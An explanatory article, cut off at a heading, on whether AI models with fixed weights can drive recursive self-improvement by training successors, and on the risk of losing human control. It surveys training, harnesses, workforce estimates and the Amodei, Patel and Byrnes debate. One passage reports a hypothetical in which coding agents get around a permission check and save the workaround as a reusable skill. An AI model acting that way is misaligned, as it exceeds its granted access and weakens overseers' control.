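# Recursive self-improvement through repeated training runs, without continual learning, and the risk of rapid loss of human control

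## How AI models are trained, fixed and replaced

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help make better AI systems, which are in turn better at making the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and it remained theoretical for decades. It has become a practical question because the companies that build large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use those models to do much of the programming for new ones. But today's language models mostly stop learning when their training ends, so progress comes from training a successor. Whether RSI can happen this way, how fast it could go, and whether people would stay in control depend on what can change in a model after training.

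### Weights and training

A language model is a neural network, a very large calculation that takes in text and gives a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Numbers inside the network, called weights, determine its output for a given input. A large model has billions of them. Training starts with roughly random weights, compares the network's output with the desired output, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions, the weights hold the model's knowledge and abilities, so two copies with the same weights are, for most purposes, the same model.

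Developers train models in stages. In pre-training, the long first stage, the network learns to predict text from across the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers and data workers collect, clean and filter the data before pre-training, which then requires large amounts of computing power. Post-training is shorter and shapes the model's skills and conduct. It includes further training on examples of good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. For a programming task, the score can simply be whether the code passes its tests.

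### Why the weights stay fixed

Once a model is in use, the computers that run it read its weights without changing them, however many conversations it has. A company may later use some of those conversations as training data, but this requires another training run and produces a new version.

*Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents that build up their own library of skills, attributes the prevalence of frozen models partly to the expense and complexity of updating weights continually. Another reason is that new training can overwrite old abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight ways of updating a system based on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, as it learned three unrelated tasks in turn (using software tools, answering questions about finance, answering questions about biology), with 500 training examples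 for each. Only one method finished with all three scores at or above their starting level. It was a form of fine-tuning in which the model from the previous stage acts as a teacher and pulls the new version back towards its old behaviour. Forgetting is therefore not inevitable, but a small model learning three short tasks is a long way from a frontier system absorbing months of research experience. Even teaching a model single facts takes some care. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes writing twenty facts into Qwen3 models one after another, and finds that varied training examples make a new fact more usable on unseen questions than plain repetition does.

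Safety testing is another reason to keep the weights of a model in use fixed. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out that fine-tuning may make a model more capable but less reliable at refusing harmful requests. They treat whether existing protections survive a long series of varied updates as an open question. If the weights are fixed, a developer at least knows that the model in use has the same weights as the one that was tested.

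### Three things people call learning

A model with fixed weights can still respond to new information. Its context is the text it has available at a given moment, such as instructions, the conversation so far, a document or an error message. The model can pick up a new notation or a correction from the context and apply it immediately, but the effect lasts only as long as that text remains in the context.

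A developer can keep information for longer by storing it outside the model. The software around a model, called its harness, consists of the instructions it always receives, the tools it may use, its memory files, and the code that decides when it acts and when it stops. A model that observes and acts in a loop within this software is usually called an agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, stresses that the harness can be inspected and edited, including by the agent itself. An agent can therefore write a note today and read it tomorrow. *Learning on the Job* (2026), from The Memory Company, tests this with two models whose weights never change. A separate memory system turns each finished episode into short rules in ordinary language, which the model can retrieve later. Success rates rose over repeated trials as the memory filled,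 but stayed flat without it. Because such memories are only text, another model can read them too, as *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026) observes.

Better notes and tools can help a model a lot on some tasks. Gradient Flow's *Self-Improvement Without the Science Fiction* describes an experiment where changes to the harness alone raised a model's pass rate from 40 to 62 percent. The same article argues that these gains have a ceiling, because a better harness gets more out of abilities the model already has but cannot supply ones it lacks. Much of the disagreement in this area is about where that ceiling lies for AI research.

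Continual learning, in the strict sense, is a lasting change to a model's weights from experience while it works. Much of the literature uses the phrase more loosely. *Learning on the Job* applies it to a model that never changes, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* counts edits to prompts and memory as well as changes to weights. The strict sense is the useful one for RSI, because the dispute is over whether context, harness and the training of successors can together achieve what changing weights would. It excludes some forms of test-time training, in which a system adjusts its weights for each input and resets them before the next. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes something closer to the strict sense, a model that learns to write instructions for updating its own weights, so that material from its context remains available after the context is gone.

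### Four things an AI system can improve

According to *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, each model Anthropic releases is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make it run faster while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as speedups of real training, since they depend heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

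In such a session, the model improves its current answer. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. This makes the program faster but doesn't change the model, so a similar request the next day starts from the same place. Timing the code matters because it gives the model outside feedback. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without such feedback, and note that nearly all recent systems of this type rely on some external check.

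The model could also improve its *harness*. It might record that most of the running time was spent moving data rather than doing arithmetic, and save a script that measures this. The next session would start with the note and the script. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes an automated version in which the system runs a batch of tasks, groups the failures into patterns, has the same model propose small edits to its own harness, and keeps the edits that pass evaluation. The weights stay fixed. Such gains can be cheap. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an agent that spent 17 hours and about $50 of computing on the harness of a model called Kimi K3, and raised the model's score on a set of 89 tasks from 69 to 79.

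Bad habits persist in the same way. Gong and colleagues imagine two coding agents that each happen to find a way around a permission check. One uses it once and saves nothing, while the other gets a high score for the task, saves the workaround as a reusable skill and applies it in later work. A model trained on that work may then learn the workaround too.

Improving the *weights* takes further training. The developer could collect thousands of the model's successful speedups and train the model on them until it applied good optimisations without notes. Chen and colleagues class this as self-improvement through a training phase, and say that the quality of the signal the system generates for itself limits the gain. This is still not continual learning, because the training happens in a separate run and the copies already at work do not change in the meantime.

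Finally, the developer could use the faster program to train the model's *successor*. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, sped up one of the low-level routines used in training Google's Gemini models by 23 percent, according to the same essay. The training run as a whole gained less, because the routine is only one part of it. The speedup doesn't improve the model that found it, but it lets the next model train for longer or draw on more experiments for the same money. The line between retraining a model and making its successor is blurry in practice, but a successor may differ in every respect, including its data, architecture, size and training method.

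Making a successor also takes much more than fast code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the steps: researchers design possible improvements, write evaluations, build the infrastructure to test ideas at scale, catch bugs and misaligned behaviour during training, and combine the successful ideas in one main training run. Failure at any step can hold up the rest. A generation is one full cycle of this process, from one model doing research to a better model doing that research.

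### What makes improvement recursive

An improvement, such as a faster program or a higher test score, is recursive only if it lasts and makes the system better at making further changes. The second condition goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on "seed AI", an AI designed to modify itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises him as saying that the system's capacity to improve has to grow, not only its performance at the task.

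Gong and colleagues give a notation that makes the difference easier to see. They write the state of a system at round *t* as

Sₜ = (Bₜ, Aₜ, θₜ)

where B is the computing machinery, A is the lasting material around the model (memory, skills, tools, workflows) and θ is the weights. An updater, U, proposes changes. An evaluator, J, guides the choice among them. The chosen change, Δ, produces the next state:

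Sₜ₊₁ = F(Sₜ, Δ)

A system can repeat this loop many times with the same U and the same J, getting steadily better at its task. The process becomes recursive when it changes the procedures that generate, judge or admit later changes. Few published systems do this. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveys 45 published systems and finds that the part that produces improvements is almost always a fixed program.

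Training successors offers a way around this. If a model does much of the research, it is a large part of the updater U, so a successor that is better at research improves U even if no one redesigns the loop. A successor that is better only at other tasks, such as writing essays, does not improve U.

Some writers require more than this. The essay *Recursive Self-Improvement* also requires the system to strengthen its own evaluator by setting itself harder tests that it still cannot cheat. The essay says that no public system does this. Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish "bounded" refinement against a fixed outside standard from an open-ended process that also revises the standard.

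The more prominent disagreement is about autonomy. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says this has not happened. Mint reports that other companies count any contribution by AI to improving models. By that definition, recursive self-improvement is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Mint that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code that creates the next. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) also use a broad definition in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report. They include AI that produces better training data for later models, but expect full automation to have the largest effects. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who distinguishes a "maximalist" version,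 in which a system designs its own successor, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI companies become more productive at an increasing rate as the gains compound.

People also disagree about what "self" means. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls it "easy" RSI when an AI creates a successor and "hard" RSI when an AI modifies itself, and suggests that neural networks may never manage the hard kind. Today's companies are pursuing the easy kind. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes the planned researcher as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision.

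None of these definitions determines how dangerous or how fast the process would be. AI progress could speed up enormously while people still chose every research direction, and a fully autonomous loop could progress slowly if each round yielded little improvement. Autonomy is better treated as a matter of degree and assessed separately from what the loop produces.

Four questions are in dispute. Can a model with fixed weights do the research needed to build a better successor? Do the gains compound, or does each generation of models add less than the last? How long does a generation take? Do humans keep control between generations?

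## The case that repeated training runs are enough

The claim is that a model with fixed weights can do the research needed to build its successor, and the successor can do the same for the next model, without any of them having to learn while it works. The core of this argument predates language models.

### Good's argument about successors

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

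The argument depends on an unstated assumption that a machine better than people at design can also design something better than itself. That doesn't necessarily follow. But if people built the machine, it should be able to improve on their best design, which is the machine itself. The assumption could still fail if each improvement is much harder to find than the last.

In this argument, each better machine is a new one. Good writes in his abstract, "Later machines will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines." He had already separated this from self-modification in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where he proposed to educate a machine, teach it its own construction, and then ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He worried that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with something much better, and suggested letting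 such a machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces similar ideas to the mathematician John von Neumann's 1949 lectures. Von Neumann too was describing machines that build other machines, and he thought that these automata had a critical level of complexity. An automaton below that level can build only simpler automata, but one above it can build others more complex than itself, and the process can become explosive.

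Good's 1962 plan resembles how models are trained today. He expected the machine to learn mainly through demonstration and through positive and negative reinforcement, and to start design work afterwards. But he never argued that it could stop learning at that point. His argument also can't settle whether a model with fixed weights could be the first machine in the series, because it defines that machine as having superhuman ability, which may include picking up a new job quickly. His argument does support the narrower claim that a machine good enough at design doesn't also need the ability to modify itself.

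### One generation, step by step

Modern versions of the argument replace "designing machines" with the daily work of an AI company. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, divide that work into formulating research questions, designing experiments, and implementing, testing and refining new systems. They consider an AI system that could do all of this work, and so could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. It would improve software, by which they mean nearly everything except the chips: the network's architecture, the training algorithm, the data, the settings of a training run and the harness.

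Suppose a company uses model N and wants model N+1 to be better at finding faults in large training programs. Current systems are uneven at this. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

The work starts with *proposals*. Many copies of model N read records of past experiments and transcripts of N's failed debugging sessions, then suggest changes, such as adding more long debugging sessions to the training data, or rewarding a model for finding the cause of an error, not just for making the error message disappear. People, or other copies of N, choose which suggestions to pursue. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can, in some situations, predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas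 will work.

Model N then writes and tests the *code* for the chosen changes. AI companies have automated this step further than any other in the process.

Model N could also create *training data and environments*. An environment is a practice task for reinforcement learning, with a way to score attempts. For example, Model N could take a thousand working training programs, introduce a fault into each, and write a check that passes only when the fault is gone. Chan and colleagues say that recent progress in mathematics and coding has relied on this kind of practice. They expect it to matter more because the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028.

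Before the company pays for a full training run, copies of N carry out *small experiments* in which they train small models of several sizes with and without each change, compare the results, and extrapolate to the size of the planned successor. The extrapolation can be wrong because some changes that help a small model don't help a large one.

The company then combines the changes that survived and starts the *main training run*. Model N monitors the measurements, diagnoses crashes and proposes repairs. Throughout the run, the training algorithm updates the weights of N+1, while those of N stay fixed.

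Finally, the company tests N+1 and, if satisfied, gives it N's job. The new model takes over the same code, data and records, but it starts out better at finding faults in training programs. If finding faults was holding up the research, the next round should go faster.

This is an idealised version of what happens now, because people at today's companies still direct the process and step in at many points. None of the steps requires model N to change its own weights.

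### Where the learning accumulates

During the small experiments, one copy of N might notice that a filter meant to remove low-quality text has been throwing away many of the best debugging sessions. Unlike a human researcher, the copy will forget this when its context disappears.

Yet the discovery can survive. The copy corrects the filter's *code*, so every later dataset benefits even if nobody remembers why the filter changed. It rebuilds the *data* to include the missing sessions. It also adds what it tried, what happened and which other explanations it ruled out to the *records of results*, where a second copy can read the entry an hour later and avoid repeating the work. When the company trains N+1 on the new data, the lesson becomes part of the *new weights*, and N+1 handles such faults without the entry.

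Model N+1 can do something that model N could not, even though N never learned anything in the strict sense. The system that has learned consists of the series of models and the code, data and records that each model leaves for the next.

Genewein and colleagues describe much the same process by analogy with human history. They compare better code and designs to genetic evolution, and reusable products of thought, such as papers, proofs, software tools and notes, to culture. Developers can distil one generation's products into the weights of the next. Their example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go. AlphaZero's network picks out promising moves, and a search program looks ahead from them to find better ones. Training then adjusts the network to pick out the better moves without a search, which makes the next search stronger. The cycle repeats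 with no change to the underlying design.

AlphaZero shows that a system can get much better by training on its own improved output. But the rules of chess determine who won, and AI research mostly lacks such a clear test. A program's running time is almost as easy to check, but nobody can score a new research direction as quickly. Genewein and colleagues therefore think self-improvement might stall or degenerate if evaluation methods can't keep up.

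A lesson written in the records is available at once to any copy of the model that reads it, but one that has to be in the weights is available only after the next training run.

Learning through successors also has an advantage over human learning. Developers can copy an AI system exactly, so a single training run gives every copy of N+1 the same knowledge at once, whereas a human laboratory has to teach each recruit separately and loses some of its knowledge whenever someone leaves. But anything a copy of N learns during a session is lost when the session ends unless it shows up in the copy's notes or the data. This could include a sense of which experiments are worth running.

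### A workforce that enlarges itself

The argument so far shows how a line of models could improve, but it gives no reason to expect the improvement to be fast. Chan and colleagues give one in a September 2026 paper. Chan's colleagues include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural network research. They discuss an intelligence explosion, in which AI compresses years of AI progress into months or less, and focus on one that better software could produce without better chips.

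Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. Earlier technologies had similar loops, since better chips run better tools for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI differs in how much of the work it takes over. A design tool speeds up part of an engineer's job, but if AI systems replace people at more and more research tasks, each advance speeds up a growing share of the whole process.

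In the supplementary material they write this relationship as

E = kA

where A is the quality of AI software, E is the effective amount of research labour, and k is a positive constant. They reach it in two ways, both of which assume full automation. If software progress halves the computing power needed to run one AI researcher, the company can run twice as many on the same chips. If progress instead makes *training* more efficient, the same chips can produce a more capable successor. Chan and colleagues then assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to the gain, and they call this assumption potentially questionable. In neither case does a researcher become more productive by learning on the job. The extra labour arrives with the new software or the new model.

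They also estimate how large this workforce could be. The unit is the token, the word or piece of a word that a language model processes at each step. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced on average about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. The division is simple:

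10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is equivalent to 20 million researchers. The number of tokens per day of work could be off by a factor of ten in either direction, so they give a range of 2 million to 200 million and summarise it as "at least millions of top human researchers". Frontier companies now employ thousands of researchers.

The estimate assumes that AI systems have reached expert level and still cost about as much to run as today's. It also counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, leaving none for customers. A model that reasons at greater length would also use more tokens for the same day's work. But even if expert-level systems cost a hundred times as much to run, the central figure would be 200,000, still far more than the research staff of any AI company.

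The usefulness of such a workforce is harder to estimate. Twenty million copies of one model may duplicate each other's efforts, and some research has to happen in sequence. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems, and add that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. The assumption of expert ability therefore matters much more than the number of copies. If fixed weights prevent a model from becoming an expert researcher, running more copies won't necessarily help.

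If the assumption holds, though, having many copies could make up for much of the learning that one individual would do. A person who improves over ten years does so partly by trying things and remembering what failed. A million copies could try those things in parallel and pool the results. Chan and colleagues also expect the workforce to keep growing. They say that at full automation, the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply it a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. They cite research showing that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, a hundredfold drop takes between about eight months and two years. Some of the fall comes from better hardware, so software improvements alone would take longer.

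### Amodei's reasons for doubting that continual learning is needed

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has defended the assumption about ability more directly than anyone else at a leading company. In February 2026 he told the columnist Ross Douthat that he doubted that continual learning was necessary, but said that nobody knows yet. He also wondered whether leaving it out might make AI safer. He explained his doubts at more length that month to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

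One of them is *generalisation from training*. Amodei recalled that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, learned from a narrow body of literary text and did poorly on other kinds. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and gained abilities that nobody had trained it for. Given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, which is in effect a crude statistical regression. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise similarly as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. On this view, a model doesn't need to learn each new job while doing it, because broad training has already given it most of what the job requires.

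*Learning within the context* is meant to cover the rest. Amodei described it as similar to human learning on the job, but somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. A context of a million tokens can hold what a person would need days or weeks to read. He gave the example of a programmer who takes six months to understand a new employer's code, whereas a model can read the code into its context and begin. He said that lack of experience at a company is not one of the main complaints he hears about Anthropic's coding agents.

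Patel replied that programming is a special case, because the code serves as an external memory that most jobs lack. Amodei answered that the example shows what context can do wherever the necessary information is available to read. Patel's objection is a fair one to Amodei's wider claim about the economy, but it applies less to AI research, much of which consists of code, logs and measurements.

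The size of the context is a more serious limit. Chan and colleagues put a day of research at 500,000 tokens, so a million-token context would hold about two days of one copy's output, while a research project lasts months. Amodei thinks companies can make contexts much longer. He calls this an engineering problem that involves training models on longer texts and finding room in the chips' memory for the intermediate results that a long context generates. Patel pointed out that context lengths had grown little in the previous two years or so, and that users report worse performance when a context gets very long. Amodei attributed the worse performance to training models on shorter contexts than they later had to handle. Until longer contexts work well, a copy will need notes and summaries to keep information for more than a few days.

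Amodei said that generalisation and learning in context "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, a large population of AI systems with the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners. He was not sure, but thought that they would provide a large fraction of it. He also said that Anthropic was working on continual learning, and that there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. His company's products have fixed weights, so he has some interest in thinking that fixed weights are enough.

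Many specialists disagree with him. Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current method of training a model and then freezing it will not reach human-level general intelligence, and they list continual learning among the missing capabilities. But they mean a system that matches the median person at most cognitive tasks, and a model could fall short of that and still be an excellent AI researcher.

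### The premises, observed and forecast

The full case rests on six premises.

1. *AI research is mostly work that software can do.* This is largely an observation. Researchers read, reason, write code and run experiments on computers. Building chips and data centres is different, but the argument about software progress leaves them out.

2. *A model with fixed weights can do this work as well as leading researchers, given suitable context, notes and tools.* This is a forecast. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems now complete research tasks that take human experts hours to days, and they mention a tentative extrapolation to projects of several months by mid-2028. They also cite Anthropic's own measurement that the share of its research and development that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026.

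3. *Models can pass on what they discover through code, data and records.* This already happens with results that a test can confirm, such as a faster program. It is a forecast for research judgement, which is harder to write down.

4. *Training on that material produces a successor that is better at AI research.* Companies have repeatedly built models that are better at research tasks, with people in charge and AI doing a growing part of the work. That models could manage this with little human help is a forecast.

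5. *A company can run enough of these models to outnumber its human researchers many times over.* The computing power exists. That expert-level models will be cheap enough to run on it is a forecast.

6. *Each generation improves enough, and arrives soon enough, to keep progress accelerating.* This is a forecast, and the evidence so far is modest. Amodei guessed in February 2026 that coding models were speeding up Anthropic's overall progress by 15 to 20 percent, compared with perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. Patel asked why, in that case, the company with the best coding model never keeps a lasting lead. Amodei replied that the effect had only just become large enough to notice. Chan and colleagues likewise say that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion.

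The first four premises are enough for recursive self-improvement through successors. The last two concern its speed, so someone could accept the first four and still expect decades of steady progress.

The lack of continual learning mainly raises doubts about whether a fixed model can do a leading researcher's work and whether it can pass on what it finds. AI could speed up research even if it did both only partly. If models could do nine tenths of the work, people could do the rest and successive models would still improve, though human working speed would limit the pace. A critic therefore has to identify some part of the research that the context, the records and the next training run all fail to supply, and that people couldn't provide without delaying everything else. Showing that fixed models learn less well than people do is not enough.

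## The case that an AI researcher must keep learning as it works

Critics of the fixed-weight route suggest that it may lack the understanding researchers build up over months of work on a problem. Researchers can't fully write this understanding down, but it makes their later experiments better than their early ones. If a model with fixed weights can't build up such understanding, and notes can't pass it on, then every copy of the model will approach the problem as a newcomer, however many copies there are.

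### What people learn on the job

Patel (2025), in *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, bases his version of this argument on his own experience with language models. He had spent perhaps more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast, to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays. He rated the models of mid-2025 five out of ten at these short, self-contained text tasks, but he thought the bigger problem was that they didn't improve with practice. His human editors got better by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked. He concludes that people are useful mainly because they build up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice, and less because of raw intelligence.

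He compares working with a model to teaching the saxophone through written instructions. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has also never played. The instructions get longer and better, but no student learns to play just by reading them.

Patel grants that models learn within a session. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the results, its next suggestions improved. But what the model had learned about his taste was lost when the session ended, and summaries preserved it badly. The coding agent Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it.

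In his February 2026 interview with Amodei, Patel also argued that if models could pick up new tasks from context, AI companies would have little reason to pay for practice environments that teach the models to use particular programs, such as the messaging service Slack. Amodei, who doubts that continual learning is necessary, replied that Anthropic, the only company he could speak for, builds such environments to produce general ability, not to teach every possible skill.

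Other researchers doubt that current methods are close to human-level AI. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that human-level AI was a decade away, and called the remaining problems "tractable, but they're still difficult". A month later Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If Sutskever is right, broad training is a poor substitute for learning on the job.

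Patel's examples come from ordinary office work, though, and an AI company has more freedom to arrange the work to suit the models. In *Dwarkesh Patel on continual learning*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued more generally that models stuck at about their 2025 level, with no continual learning, would still transform the economy because people would build around what the models can do. A laboratory could similarly divide its research into pieces that a newcomer with good notes can finish. Patel expects text summaries to work better in software engineering than elsewhere, and much of AI research is software engineering. It is more doubtful that this approach would work for judging which line of research deserves another month.

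### Why better notes may not be enough

In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* and the discussion below it, Steven Byrnes makes the stronger claim that no set of notes, however good, can replace changes to the weights.

Byrnes's main example is a thought experiment. Developers train a language model on text with no linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) or anything that depends on it, then put several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that the books don't cover, or develop the subject further.

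Byrnes's argument starts with how a model writes each token, in one pass through a fixed series of layers that each build on the results of the layers before. The ideas of linear algebra also build on each other. A student can't understand eigenvectors until she understands matrix multiplication, and for that she has to know what a matrix is. She spends weeks on this, and her brain changes as she goes, so she can now build on a sentence that baffled her last week. The model's weights don't change, so it has to make sense of the whole subject again in every pass, and its own notes are just more text that it doesn't understand. Byrnes says that if the student could send her notes back to her younger self, the younger self would still need the weeks of study.

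One participant in the discussion of Byrnes's post replied that a model doesn't have to do everything in one pass. If a model has *L* layers, a single pass allows at most *L* steps in sequence. But if it writes *T* tokens of reasoning, it makes *T* passes, and because each new token goes back in at the first layer, it can chain together up to about

T × L steps.

The model could write itself an explanation of matrices that suits the way it reads, and use that explanation in later passes. Reinforcement learning could reward it for writing explanations that help. Byrnes answered that such an explanation is only another page of the textbook for the model to read. What the last layer has worked out can reach the first layer only as written tokens, and he doubts that any text could explain eigenvectors in one pass to a model new to the subject. The participant conceded that current models are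 bad at this kind of learning, and that reinforcement learning would be an inefficient way to teach it.

Nobody had run the experiment when Byrnes wrote. He points to indirect evidence, such as the billions of dollars companies spend on pre-training data and the trouble models have with unusual private code whose many parts depend on each other. Both fit his theory, but there are other explanations. Models might struggle with private code because their contexts are too short or because they search it badly.

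It is also unclear how much of AI research requires new concepts as deep as those of linear algebra. The same participant thought many improvements could still come from statistics, reinforcement learning and performance engineering, which models already know from training. Byrnes says something similar about shorter tasks. He thinks a person who had read two billion lines of code (about a century of reading day and night) could complete an eight-hour programming task just by recombining familiar ideas. So even if Byrnes is right, models with fixed weights might make a lot of progress in AI research before they reached a step that needed a really new idea.

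At that point the successor's training run is supposed to help by putting the new idea into the weights. Byrnes doubts this too. He believes a closed system of language models can't both invent useful concepts and train them into its own weights. When someone pointed to a recent system that seemed to make progress in mathematics this way, he declined to argue the general point ("Time will tell!"). But he objected that the system relied on proof-checking software, which human mathematicians had long done without.

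This second doubt is more serious for recursive self-improvement, because if retraining works, poor notes only slow the research until the next model arrives. But Byrnes gives less argument for it. An AI company is also not a closed system, since its experiments provide outside feedback much as the proof checker did, although they are slower and harder to interpret.

### Six months into a failing project

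Suppose a researcher has spent six months on a method that presents training data in order of difficulty. It helps small models but has failed on every large one she has tested. She has to decide whether to change the method, test it again or give up. How well would a fresh copy of an AI model do if it took over with only her notes?

The full record would not fit in its context. Chan and colleagues put a day of research at about 500,000 tokens, so 125 working days come to

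125 × 500,000 = 62.5 million tokens,

or more than sixty contexts of a million tokens each. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* gives a figure of the same order. It estimates that about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work experience, if text and audio are enough to represent it. Screenshots take far more space. A million tokens hold at most half an hour of them, and eight months would need 10 billion. Longer contexts could therefore solve the storage problem for research that consists mostly of text, provided that models can use all that text well.

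Until then the copy needs notes. *Prosaic Continual Learning* works through an example in which a model has a context of a million tokens, uses half of it for each task, and saves about 1,000 tokens of new memories when the task is done. At ten tasks a day, the memories fill the other half in

500,000 ÷ (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By then the company has released a better model, which inherits the memories, compresses them and continues the work. At one such task a day, the six-month project would produce 125,000 tokens of notes, which fit easily. But that is only 0.2 percent of the record, and the usefulness of the notes depends on what was kept.

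Good notes would record the settings and result of every run, the bugs found and the explanations ruled out. The copy could read in minutes what took the researcher months to establish. It might judge the project better than she does, because it has not spent half a year hoping the method will work. The company could also give the notes to a hundred copies and ask each for a different explanation of the failures.

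The notes would probably leave out things the researcher never thought to record. She may have seen enough training runs to know that a certain bump in the measurements means nothing. She remembers feeling sure of explanations that turned out to be wrong, and has learned to distrust similar hunches. If she has come to think about the problem in new terms, the copy may find those terms in the notes but be unable to reason with them, which is Byrnes's worry. The copy may also reverse a sensible decision because nobody wrote down the reason for it, as happened to Patel.

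Better record-keeping would help with some of this. The researcher could write down a prediction before each run, and the company could keep the full logs for later copies to search. In experiments, memory files have raised success rates on repeated tasks, but deciding whether to abandon a research programme is harder to write down as a rule. Lost judgement matters less when experiments are cheap, because many copies can make up for it by trying more things. But a company can afford only a few very large training runs, so a bad decision about one is expensive.

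The company might instead use *task-specific post-training* to put the lessons into the weights. It could show a model the first half of each past experiment and reward it for predicting the result. Patel objects that his editors never needed a specially built exercise for each part of their job. He can imagine a model that designs its own practice for whatever skills it lacks, but thinks this would be very hard to achieve. The company in the example would also have little data, since six months of large experiments may yield only a few dozen results.

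LoRA, a cheaper form of post-training, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, it works for small updates but can't handle larger changes in skill.

Training on many narrow tasks might still teach a model how to learn new ones. A reader commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggests testing whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, with no further training. If they do, the practice environments that Patel treats as a sign of weakness could be part of the solution.

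### Seed AI and trained networks

An older reason to doubt that today's models could improve themselves recursively is that they can't rewrite themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky's seed AI was a program that could read its own source code, understand what each part was for and replace the parts that worked badly. In one of his examples, the AI has to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old algorithm itself, it can install the new one and immediately think better, including about what to improve next.

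A trained neural network is different from the seed AI that Yudkowsky described. Nobody wrote its weights, and they don't divide neatly into parts with known purposes. A model that could inspect its own weights would see billions of numbers, and even with the best tools for interpreting them, it would struggle to edit them the way a programmer edits well-written software. To get a better network, it would have to train one, which takes time and a great deal of money. Some critics conclude that AI systems may well help build better ones, but that the sudden takeoff Yudkowsky expected from seed AI is much less likely.

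But the program that *trains* the network is ordinary code that people and models can read and edit. An AI researcher that improves this program does something close to Yudkowsky's example, except that the benefit goes to its successor, after a training run. The objection is therefore a better argument about the loop's speed than about whether the loop can work.

Direct access to the weights might not add much anyway. In *Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)*, Jacob Pfau points out that a system able to edit its own weights would still have to find which edits help. Ordinary training faces the same problem, and Pfau sees no reason why self-inspection should make it more than somewhat easier. He notes that people would not know which changes to make to their own brains, even with tools that could make them cleanly. If he is right, seed AI loses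 much of its special power, and being unable to read their own weights is only a small handicap for today's models.

### A proposed threshold of self-knowledge

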